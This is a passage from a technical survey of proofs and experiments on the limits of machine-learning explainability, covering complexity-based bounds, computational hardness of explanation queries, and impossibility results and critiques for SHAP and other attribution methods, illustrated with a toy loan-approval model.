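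If an explanation has to describe the mechanism, the same result looks harmless. A network with substitute weights computes its answer differently, so a faithful explanation of it should differ too. Treating the mismatch as a failure requires implementation invariance of something that is meant to describe the implementation. Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers often assume, without saying so, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, and the networks $f$ and $g$ are a counterexample to this assumption.

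Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later in 2019 with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that whether attention counts as explanation depends on the definition of explanation, and that attention could provide one explanation of an output without being the only possible one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen substitute weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the network frozen, a combination that no training process had produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained entire networks to match the original predictions while attending to different words. To test whether attention weights carried useful information, they imposed the weights on a simpler network that processed each word without its context. This network classified texts better with the original weights than with the ones trained to be different.

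## Proofs that simple explanations of complex models lose information

Sarkar claims that bigger models get worse explanations. He bases this on experiments that have repeatedly shown that too much information overwhelms people and undermines the explanation. If an explanation can hold only a fixed amount of information, explaining a billion parameters takes a thousand times more compression than explaining a million. Better formats help a little, since a picture can convey more than a paragraph for the same effort, but within any one format the compression ratio still rises with model size.

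Sarkar concludes that explainability "may never win the race against complexity" and predicts a crisis when people want more explanations than anyone can produce. He finds this less troubling than it sounds, partly because people routinely explain themselves without describing what happened in their brains. A canceled bus is enough to explain why an employee arrived late. People can also use models that nobody can explain, or even models that are wrong. For centuries astronomers predicted the planets' movements accurately with a theory that put the Earth at the center. Sarkar cites interviews and diary studies in which people rarely wanted explanations from everyday systems such as media recommenders. This finding offers little reassurance about medicine or criminal justice, and he concedes that people may use the same general-purpose model for trivial and serious work.

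The compression argument is informal and doesn't establish how much information an explanation has to lose. Other researchers have tried to prove limits by replacing "complex" and "simple" with exactly defined quantities.

### The shortest description of a model

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures both the model and the explanation by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. The earlier odd-number-of-switches function is simple by this measure, while a function with no pattern is complex because its shortest program is little more than a table of all its outputs. Switching programming languages changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translator between the two languages has a fixed length.

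For Rao, an explanation of a model $f$ is another function $g$ that approximates $f$ and is simple enough for a person to follow. Writing $K$ for Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ for a fixed constant, Rao's complexity gap theorem is:

$$\text{if } K(g) < K(f) - c, \text{ then } f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

If $g$ is simpler than $f$, meaning $K(g) < K(f)$, the two must give different outputs on at least one input. Otherwise they would be the same function, and the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$. Then $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption that $g$ is simpler.

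Rudin remarked that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model. More precisely, such an explanation can be much shorter than the network as its engineers wrote it, but it can't be shorter than the shortest program for the same function.

A counting argument shows that very few models have a short, perfect explanation. Ten yes/no features have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and a yes/no model assigns one of two outputs to each, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible models. There are only $2^{101} - 1$ programs of 100 bits or less, and each computes at most one function. Fewer than one model in $2^{923}$ therefore has a perfect explanation of at most 100 bits, which is about a dozen typed characters.

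An imperfect explanation might still be good enough, so it matters how close a short one can get. Rao calculates this for functions chosen at random. On average, any one explanation agrees with a random function on half of the 1,024 inputs, and the chance that it agrees on at least three quarters is below $2^{-184}$. There are almost $2^{101}$ short explanations, so the chance that any of them agrees on at least three quarters is below $2^{-83}$.

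Rao states this result for explanations almost as long as the full table of outputs, but that claim is too strong. An explanation could list the right outputs for 60% of the inputs and give the rest whichever output is more common among them, and it would be wrong on at most 20% of all inputs. The proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. For 30 yes/no features, that is more than 190 million bits, so the result still covers any explanation a person would read.

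### One disagreement or many

Trained models are not random functions, and for a particular model the gap theorem guarantees only one disagreement. Suppose a bank's model computes the loan score from the earlier example but also reads a 1,000-bit customer code, and returns 0 for one particular code. If that code has no pattern, any exact description of the model has to include it, which adds about 1,000 bits. An explanation that leaves out the code is far simpler than the model, and it is wrong for one code in $2^{1000}$. No customer is ever likely to have that code by chance. (If someone planted it as a back door, of course, the omission would matter a great deal.)

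So a large gap in complexity doesn't have to mean a large error. Rao states a theorem that the error must rise with the model's complexity, but the proof contains a mistake. Rao argues that the smallest possible error shrinks in proportion to $C^{-\gamma}$ as the model's complexity $C$ grows, but then uses $C^{\gamma}$ in the next step. With the minus sign kept, the guaranteed error would get smaller for more complex models. Rao also concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow and negligible error together. The gap theorem does imply that a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, but the errors could be rare.

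The number of parameters sets only an upper limit on a network's Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters can't go much above 16 billion bits, because a program could list the parameters, but a network that has learned a simple function is far below that limit. Rao proves that a function with a short program always has an equally short perfect explanation. Sarkar himself mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. Nobody can settle how complex a given network is by calculation, because no general procedure for computing Kolmogorov complexity exists.

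A better reason to expect capable models to be complex is that many of their tasks are. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four conditions cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance in it, an explanation that people can follow, and complete faithfulness to the model's behavior. By complete faithfulness they mean that someone could use the explanation to compute the model's output probabilities as precisely as they liked. They treat shortness as a minimum requirement for an explanation that people can follow. Apart from small terms, their inequality is

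$$\text{explanation length} + \text{average surprise} \;\geq\; \text{average of } C(Y \mid X)$$

Here $C(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output $Y$ from the input $X$. The average surprise, which is the logarithm of a standard performance measure called perplexity, is lower when the model gives the right outputs higher probability. The inequality can be understood as a fact about file compression. Someone with the explanation could reconstruct the model's predictions, and would then need only as many extra bits as the surprise to specify the right output. The explanation and the extra bits together describe the output, so their combined length can't be less than $C(Y \mid X)$.

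This result doesn't depend on parameter counts, so it avoids the weakness in Sarkar's version. But the length of the outputs limits what it can prove. A yes-or-no loan decision fits in one bit, so the inequality requires almost nothing of a loan model's explanation. Even for a chatbot, the shortest program for an answer is never much longer than the answer. The inequality therefore can't rule out a faithful explanation about as long as one of the chatbot's answers, although nobody has found one.

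### More inputs and smaller neighborhoods

Rao also examined how explanations lengthen as a model takes more inputs. Suppose the model is a Lipschitz function, meaning that its output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between inputs. An approximate explanation can divide the input space into small cells and give one output value for each. With ten divisions per input, a model with two inputs needs 100 cells, and one with ten inputs needs ten billion. For $d$ inputs and a permitted error of $\delta$, the length of the explanation grows roughly as $(L/\delta)^d$.

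But a grid is only one way to explain a model, and other ways may be much shorter. For example, one sentence can explain a model that averages 1,000 inputs. Rao describes the exponential growth as intrinsic to the problem, but the minimum length the paper derives grows only in proportion to $d$. Some smooth functions do need something like the full grid, such as a function with either a small bump or a small dent, chosen at random, in each cell. Rao's proofs give no reason to think that trained models resemble such functions.

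The difficulty can also be less than the number of inputs suggests, because real data usually fill only a small part of the space. Photographs have many thousands of pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look like static. Rao shows that if an explanation has to be accurate only on data that occur, the exponent becomes the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the data vary. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 features lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, so the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000.

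Another way to simplify an explanation is to restrict it to the neighborhood of one input, as LIME does. Rao proves that, for any given length, the best local explanation has a worst-case error no larger than that of the best global one. This follows because the global explanation also covers the neighborhood. The local explanation can often be simpler, too. For example, among loan applicants with a good credit history, the score is $0.3 + 0.7I$, with no interaction.

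Rao goes further and argues that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighborhood's radius, however many inputs there are. The proof works for neighborhoods so small that a single output value is accurate enough throughout. For larger neighborhoods, Rao divides the space into cells again but doesn't count the bits needed to store each cell's value, so the explanation's length may still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

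### The work of finding an explanation

Even when a short explanation exists, it may take a long time to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions. To illustrate these questions, suppose the bank approves anyone with a loan score of at least 0.6, so that only applicants with both a good income and a good history get a loan.

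One question, the minimum change, is how few features would have to change to reverse a decision. For an approved applicant the answer is one, since losing either advantage leads to rejection. Another question, the smallest sufficient reason, is which features form the smallest set whose values settle the decision whatever the other features are. An approval needs both features, but for an applicant with neither advantage, the bad income alone settles the rejection. The last main question, counting completions, is how many ways of filling in the remaining features lead to approval when some are fixed. With a good income fixed, one of the two possible completions does. Barceló and colleagues also considered the task of checking whether a proposed set of features is a sufficient reason.

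With two yes/no features, anyone can answer all of these by trying the four possible applicants. With 50, there are about $10^{15}$ possible inputs, so a practical method needs a shortcut. Barceló and colleagues looked for shortcuts in decision diagrams, perceptrons and neural networks. Decision diagrams generalize decision trees, which sort inputs by testing one feature at a time. Perceptrons are linear models that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. The neural networks are made of layers of ReLU units.

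| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A method runs in "polynomial time" if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which computer scientists treat as manageable. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of the other classes. Proposed solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, as are counterexamples for a coNP-complete one. Computer scientists believe that $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder than both, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder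 still.

In a perceptron, each feature pushes the decision by a fixed amount, so a program can find the minimum change by flipping the features that help most, in order, until the decision reverses. Neural networks have no such order in general, because their units can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ computes NOT, and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ computes AND. A network can therefore encode any logical formula, and a question about its decision can be as hard as any problem that such a formula can express.

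Barceló and colleagues see these results as support for the common belief that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks. They found no clear ranking between linear models and trees, because finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for perceptrons, while counting is easier for decision diagrams. Exact counting is in the same complexity class for perceptrons as for neural networks, but an efficient method can approximate the count for a perceptron, which under standard assumptions is not possible for a network.

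The table doesn't separate deep networks from shallow ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. To compare depths, Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity, which measures difficulty more finely by treating one part of the problem, here the number of features that may change, as small. By this measure, finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This result comes closer than most of these proofs to showing that bigger networks are harder to explain. But it covers only one of the questions, limits the number of digits in each weight, and assumes that a hierarchy of complexity classes is strict, which nobody has proved. It also doesn't establish whether a network with 7 layers is harder to explain than one with 6.

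Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) found in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that whether explaining one decision takes less computation than explaining a whole model depends on the type of model. They compared finding the smallest sufficient reason for one input with finding the smallest set of features that settles the decision for every input. For linear models, the local problem can be solved in polynomial time and the global one is coNP-complete. For decision trees, the local problem is NP-complete and the global one can be solved in polynomial time. Both problems are hard for neural networks, but the local one is harder.

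The global version can be easier because there are fewer sets to search through. A single decision may have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, while a model has exactly one minimal global set. In the loan example, an applicant with a bad income and a bad history has two minimal reasons for rejection, since either is enough alone. The only minimal set for the whole model contains both features. Rao's comparison of local and global explanations concerned their length and accuracy, so this finding doesn't conflict with it.

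Anyone can follow a decision tree's path to a decision, but finding the smallest reason for that decision is NP-complete, so a model that is easy to read can still be hard to compute explanations for. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) reaches similar conclusions about other models with readable rules. For example, some explanations are harder to compute for decision sets (unordered if-then rules) than for decision trees. The paper also gives efficient methods for restricted cases, such as some in which the explanation or certain parts of the model are small.

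A model's size can also be a poor guide to this kind of difficulty. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, which combine the votes of several smaller models. Finding the minimum change takes polynomial time for one linear model but is NP-complete for an ensemble of two. The proof uses the subset-sum puzzle, where the task is to determine whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, such as 100. One linear model can vote yes when the total is at least 100, and another when it is at most 100. If approval requires both votes, the ensemble approves only selections that add up to exactly 100, so finding a change that leads to approval means solving the puzzle.

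For ensembles of decision trees, by contrast, four of the five kinds of explanation that Bassan and colleagues studied take polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, though the degree of the polynomial rises with that number. Shrinking the trees doesn't help when there are many of them. Explanations are therefore easier to compute for an ensemble of a few deep trees than for one of many shallow trees.

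All these comparisons rest on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which implies that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. A bigger limitation is that the results concern the worst case. Researchers prove hardness by constructing models that encode puzzles, and training may never produce similar models. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and don't claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability.

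### The cost of exact Shapley values

A model with $n$ features has $2^n$ possible groups of features, so the computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with $n$. The number of groups is about a million for 20 features, a billion for 30 and $10^{30}$ for 100, and SHAP may have to run the model many times for each group.

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP* that exact Shapley values are efficient to compute for tree-based models and for additive models, which sum separate terms, but #P-hard for neural networks. Bassan and colleagues list exact Shapley values as #P-complete even for linear classifiers. That result applies to the yes-or-no decision a classifier makes by comparing its score with a threshold. It is consistent with the formula $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which gives the interventional values for a linear model immediately, because the formula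 explains the score rather than the decision.

For neural networks, software usually estimates Shapley values instead of calculating them exactly. Boetius and colleagues warn that these estimates can be inaccurate when a model is highly non-linear or its features interact strongly. The estimates have been difficult to check because exact values were available only for very small networks and for other kinds of model, which may not be representative.

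Their method, VeriSHAP, calculates upper and lower limits on how much a feature could contribute to any group in a large batch, instead of going through the groups one at a time. It then splits batches into smaller ones, which tightens the limits, until the overall limits on the Shapley value are as close as the user wants. For a linear model, the limits meet at the first step. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, so the method can also finish early when a batch falls within one piece. Boetius and colleagues report that it handles search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could. The running time can still be exponential in the worst case, and an exact score may not give users the information they want.

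### Explanations of part of a model

Like Rudin's argument, the proofs by Rao and by Suzuki and Wang apply to explanations that stand in for the whole model. Most people who ask for an explanation want much less. Suzuki and Wang conclude from their result that explanation methods should cover only the parts of a model's behavior that matter for the application, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. Rao recommends that regulators set separate requirements for each purpose, specifying the relevant range of inputs and a tolerable error.

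The limits on length barely constrain such narrow explanations. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a good income would have led to approval. That explanation takes one sentence whether the model has ten parameters or ten billion, and it can be exactly true. But the smallest change that would reverse the decision is hard to find, and for neural networks the problem is NP-complete. The bank can check that a proposed change reverses the decision by running the model once, though this doesn't rule out a smaller one.

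A sufficient reason can be just as short but much harder to verify. To confirm that a bad income was enough for the rejection, the bank has to rule out approval for every combination of the other features. Running the model on a sample of combinations might find a counterexample, but it can't prove the claim. With 50 other yes/no features and no shortcut, checking every combination at a million per second would take more than 35 years.

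## Proofs about what attribution scores cannot reveal

Attribution scores are short and usually quick to estimate, so people often use them to guess how a model would respond to a change. A bank might take a positive score for income to mean that a higher income would help the applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at questions like this. The paper cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

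The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness again means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, which here is the average output over all the baseline inputs. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score is what the method would give if that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

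### The user's task as a hypothesis test

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as one feature increases near a particular input. The user sees only the attribution scores and answers "rises" or "falls" by some rule, which may involve chance. Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by two numbers. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the output rises, for whichever rising model the rule handles worst. Sensitivity is the same probability for falling models. Their theorem is

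$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both numbers, and one who always answers "rises" gets 1 and 0. Each pair adds up to 1, and by the theorem no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a higher total.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a bank scores applicants on income $x$ alone. The applicant has an income of 1, in units of $50,000, and the baseline is an income of 0. Consider two models:

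$$A(x) = x \qquad\qquad B(x) = 3x - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal the whole difference, which is 1 in both models. But a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's output in $A$ and lower it in $B$, whose output rises to 1.5 at an income of 0.5 and then falls.

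A user who sees only the score of 1 can't tell which model the bank uses. If the user's rule is to answer "falls" with probability $q$ on seeing that score, the answer is right for $A$ with probability $1-q$ and for $B$ with probability $q$. The rule's specificity is therefore at most $1-q$ and its sensitivity at most $q$, so they can't add up to more than 1.

The full proof repeats this construction for any two behaviors near the input and any score. Close to the input, the model follows the chosen behavior. Further away, it continues as a straight line, with the slope chosen so that the average output over the baseline produces the desired score. For models with several features, Bilodeau and colleagues add up functions of this kind, and linearity reduces each feature's score to the one-feature case. They can also construct models that behave identically near the input but have completely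 different scores.

Gradients do distinguish the two models, since the slope at the applicant's income is 1 in $A$ and −1 in $B$. The theorem doesn't apply to gradients because they are not complete. They are reliable for small enough changes, though how small depends on the model. In $B$, the slope of −1 correctly suggests that lowering the income would raise the score, but this holds only down to an income of 0.5.

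### How rich the model has to be

The construction fails for linear models because a linear model has the same slope everywhere, so a user can calculate that slope by dividing the score by the feature's distance from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore assume a moderately rich family of models, including functions that follow either candidate behavior near the input and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. They also assume that the baseline includes some inputs outside that neighborhood, as an all-black image or a set of training data usually does.

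A network with enough ReLU units can represent any function made of straight pieces. For incomes of zero or more, two units are enough to represent $B$, which equals $3\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$.

This theorem links the richness of a model family to the failure of explanations more precisely than the results on description length do. It sets a threshold that even small networks cross, and doesn't show a steady decline with size. Past the threshold, the guarantee is no better than a coin toss, so it can't get any worse. The limit is the same for a few dozen parameters as for a billion. The theorem therefore supports the view that networks are harder to explain than linear models, but not that large networks are harder to explain than small ones.

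The theorem is also about guarantees for a whole family of models. Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases, so the scores could still be informative about the networks that training usually produces. The user could also rule out $B$ if they knew that the bank had built its model so that a higher income never lowers the score.

### Negative scores for features that raise the output

To see what happens on average, Bilodeau and colleagues studied a family of models too simple for the theorem to apply. One case is

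$$f(x) = ax^2 - x$$

where $a$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve centered on 0). Suppose the input to explain is $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal chance. The output at $x = 1$ is $a - 1$. Over the baseline, $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 0.64, so the average output is $0.64a$. Any complete method must then give $x$ a score of

$$(a - 1) - 0.64a = 0.36a - 1$$

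The slope at $x = 1$ is $2a - 1$. If $a = 1$, the score is −0.64 but the slope is 1, so raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11. The score is correct as a comparison, because the output of 0 is 0.64 below the baseline average. It misleads only a user who takes the minus sign to mean that raising $x$ would lower the output.

The score and the slope have opposite signs whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the signs disagree in at least a quarter of cases for baselines like this one and for higher powers in place of the square.

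In this example, a user who knew the formula could work out from the score of −0.64 that $a = 1$, and then calculate the slope. The mistake is reading the sign of a score as the direction of an effect. But in the richer families that the theorem covers, no way of reading the scores is sure to work.

### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested whether the same problem arises with ordinary trained networks. They used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained the outputs for 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs.

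One task was recourse, which means finding out how to change an input to get a better result. The researchers checked whether a feature's score exceeded a threshold to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. The other task was detecting spurious features, which a model should ignore but may be using, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For this task, they used the score's absolute value to predict whether varying the feature changed the output more than in 80% of comparable cases. They tried 40 thresholds in each task.

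SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Integrated Gradients' results depended on the choice of baseline, but nobody could have known in advance which baseline would work better. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better than guessing on some of the tasks with tabular data. On images, every method was about as good as guessing. The networks classified wines with 100% accuracy and handwritten digits with 99%, so poor training doesn't explain these results.

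Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tables had learned simpler functions than those for images, which might explain the difference in results. But the image networks also had a different architecture and many more inputs, so the difference doesn't confirm that more complex models are harder to explain. Each image feature was a single pixel, and few people want to know the effect of one pixel. The experiment did not compare small and large networks on the same data, so it can't isolate the effect of size.

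### Querying the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question exactly and running the model enough times to answer it. Suppose a user wants to know whether increasing a feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature does. If the output does change by 0.01 somewhere in that range, this limit on its rate of change means it must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range. One query at a random point has at least a one-in-five chance of detecting a change, and 11 such queries have a probability above 90%. If the model ignores the feature, the queries produce no false alarms.

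The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries, and the number could be far higher if the model responded only in one corner of the range.

These results are not evidence that people need a model's internals to answer questions about its behavior, because querying the model also uses only its inputs and outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients fall short because their scores compare an output with a distant baseline, while the user is asking about small changes to the input. Direct queries answer that question, although they reveal no more about the model's mechanism than the scores do.

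### Why the methods disagree

The theorem does not apply to LIME and gradients because they are not complete, but they have other limits. These follow from a finding by Han and colleagues that eight methods, including these two, all fit a linear function to the model near one input. The methods differ in which inputs they use for the fit and in whether they match the model's outputs or its slopes.

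| Method | Inputs used for the fit | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Copies with tiny random changes | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Copies with larger random changes | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Copies with larger random changes | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Copies shrunk very slightly toward zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Copies shrunk by every fraction down to zero | Slopes |
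| LIME | Copies with random features removed, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | The same copies, with the weights that produce Shapley values | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Copies with one feature removed at a time | Outputs |

Two of these fits conflict on the earlier example, $f(x) = x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$. The slope there is 1, so gradients give $x$ a score of 1. But the function is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so its average slope between them is 0, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives a score of 0. The scores differ because gradients describe the function right next to the input, while Integrated Gradients describes the whole stretch from zero to the input.

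Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about learning and optimization. Let $d$ be the worst error of the best possible linear explanation over the whole range of inputs:

$$d = \min_{g}\ \max_{x}\ \text{error of } g \text{ at } x$$

However accurate a linear explanation is in one neighborhood, its largest error in some other neighborhood is at least $d$, the largest error of the best linear fit over the whole input range. For $x^2 - x$ on inputs from 0 to 2, the best straight line is off by up to 0.5, so $d = 0.5$. The gradient's line, $x - 1$, is exact at $x = 1$ but off by 1 at both ends of the range. The flat line from Integrated Gradients is off by 2 at $x = 2$.

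The short proof is that an explanation that can't match the model everywhere has a point where it matches worst, and some neighborhood contains that point. If that point is far from any input of interest, the user has little reason to worry. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is more troubling because it applies to the neighborhood of the input the user asked about.

Unlike that theorem, Han and colleagues' result guarantees an error that grows with one kind of complexity, the distance $d$ between the model's function and the nearest linear one. The guarantee doesn't depend on parameter count, since $d$ is zero for a network of any size that has learned a linear function.

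Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without choosing a neighborhood. As a minimum standard for choosing among methods, they suggest that an explanation should be able to recover the model when the model is linear. Different neighborhoods don't account for all disagreement, though. Han and colleagues note that, as far as they know, LIME software doesn't test its linear fit on altered copies that were set aside, although such testing is normal in machine learning. The fit may therefore reflect chance patterns in a small sample.

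### Credit for irrelevant features

The impossibility theorem covers features that can take many values. It doesn't apply to the trial study, because an eligibility criterion in a clinical trial is either applied or dropped. But scores for yes/no features can mislead too. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found this in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* by comparing exact Shapley values with minimal sufficient reasons, the irreducible sets of features that determine an output. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

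One of their examples is a function of three yes/no features, which could represent a loan policy. If the applicant is already a customer ($x_1 = 1$), the bank looks only at her record with the bank ($x_2$). If not, it looks only at a credit bureau's report ($x_3$).

| Customer ($x_1$) | Good record ($x_2$) | Good report ($x_3$) | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
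| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bank rejects every customer with a bad record, whatever their report says. The report is therefore irrelevant for a customer with a bad record and a good report, yet its Shapley value is 1/8 if all eight types of applicant are equally likely. (Conditional and interventional SHAP agree here because the features are independent.) The report gets this credit from orders in which it is added before customer status. For instance, adding the good report first raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4, because the report decides the outcome for applicants who are not customers.

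The opposite error occurs for a customer with a good record and a good report, whom the bank approves. Being a customer is relevant because, together with the good record, it guarantees approval. But its Shapley value is zero, since adding it raises the average output by 1/4 when only the record has already been added and lowers it by 1/4 when only the report has, and these contributions cancel out.

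Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features to see how common such cases are. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature got a non-zero score for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input in 61.72% of the functions, and got the largest score for at least one input in 1.90%. Across all combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of cases and got the largest score in about 0.16%. These frequencies are for all such functions and may be quite different for trained models.

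Later papers extended the finding to larger and less artificial models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes/no features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with continuous inputs and a continuous output, where fixing one feature determines the output, but that feature scores 0 and the other scores 1/2.

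These proofs concern exact Shapley values, which the SHAP software only estimates. Huang and Marques-Silva found that the software ranked all the features in the same order as the exact values in only 113 of 3,200 cases from six datasets.

### Whether irrelevance means unimportance

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that the smallest sets of changes that reverse a prediction never include an irrelevant feature. The rejected customer, for example, could get the loan with a good record or by not being a customer, and neither route involves changing her bureau report. The paper uses this result to answer the objection that relevance and Shapley values can be expected to disagree because they measure different things.

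But her report still matters, because its value determines which other changes would work, even though the report never has to change. If she were not a customer, the bank would approve her, but only because her report is good.

The Shapley value of 1/8 is also a correct answer to a question about averages, since a good report improves an applicant's chances across the bank's applicants as a whole. The property that Lundberg and Lee proved for absent features doesn't rule out this value either, because the report affects some of the model's decisions. The counterexamples show that a score can't be relied on to identify what settled one decision, which is how a rejected applicant would naturally read it.

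### Changing the value function

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the critics later argued that the fault lies in the value function, the rule that assigns a number to each group of features, and not in the formula for Shapley values (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). SHAP assigns each group the model's average output when the features in that group are known. They propose assigning 1 if the group is enough to determine the output and 0 if it isn't, then applying the usual formula. This gives the following scores for the two customers above.

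| Feature | Rejected customer: SHAP | Rejected customer: corrected | Approved customer: SHAP | Approved customer: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | −1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Record | −3/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Report | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/6 |

The irrelevant report now gets a score of zero for the rejected customer, and every relevant feature gets a nonzero score. Létoffé and colleagues proved that this holds in general.

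The corrected scores have drawbacks. They are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant. They also ignore how far the output moves once it has moved enough to count as different. And they are harder to compute, because the computation requires checking whether each group determines the output, a problem that is coNP-complete for neural networks. Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard even for certain logic circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time.

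They also tried a less computationally demanding repair, which runs the ordinary SHAP software on a modified model that outputs 1 when the original output stays the same and 0 when it changes. On six small decision trees that earlier work had used to demonstrate the problem, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases with the original models and in none with the modified ones. This repair is not guaranteed to work, because yes/no models can still produce misleading scores.

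For larger models, Létoffé and colleagues estimate the corrected scores by checking whether a group of features settles the output within a sample of inputs. They compared the resulting top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Their report of "essentially no correlation" overstates the result. The average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers and about 0.7 on another small dataset, but zero on images of handwritten digits. The flowers have four features and the images have 784 pixels, and even unrelated rankings share fewer of their top five when there are more features to choose from. The comparison shows that the two kinds of score often differ in practice, but it can't establish which is more useful.

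SHAP's defenders appeal to its usefulness. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defense that acknowledges SHAP's limitations but points to discoveries in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. They answer that popularity can't establish rigor, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions that rest on SHAP. The citation count is not evidence of accuracy. The discoveries are better evidence, at least where later experiments confirmed them, because they suggest that SHAP can help scientists find hypotheses worth testing. This benefit depends on being able to run a test, which a rejected loan applicant usually can't do.

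## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

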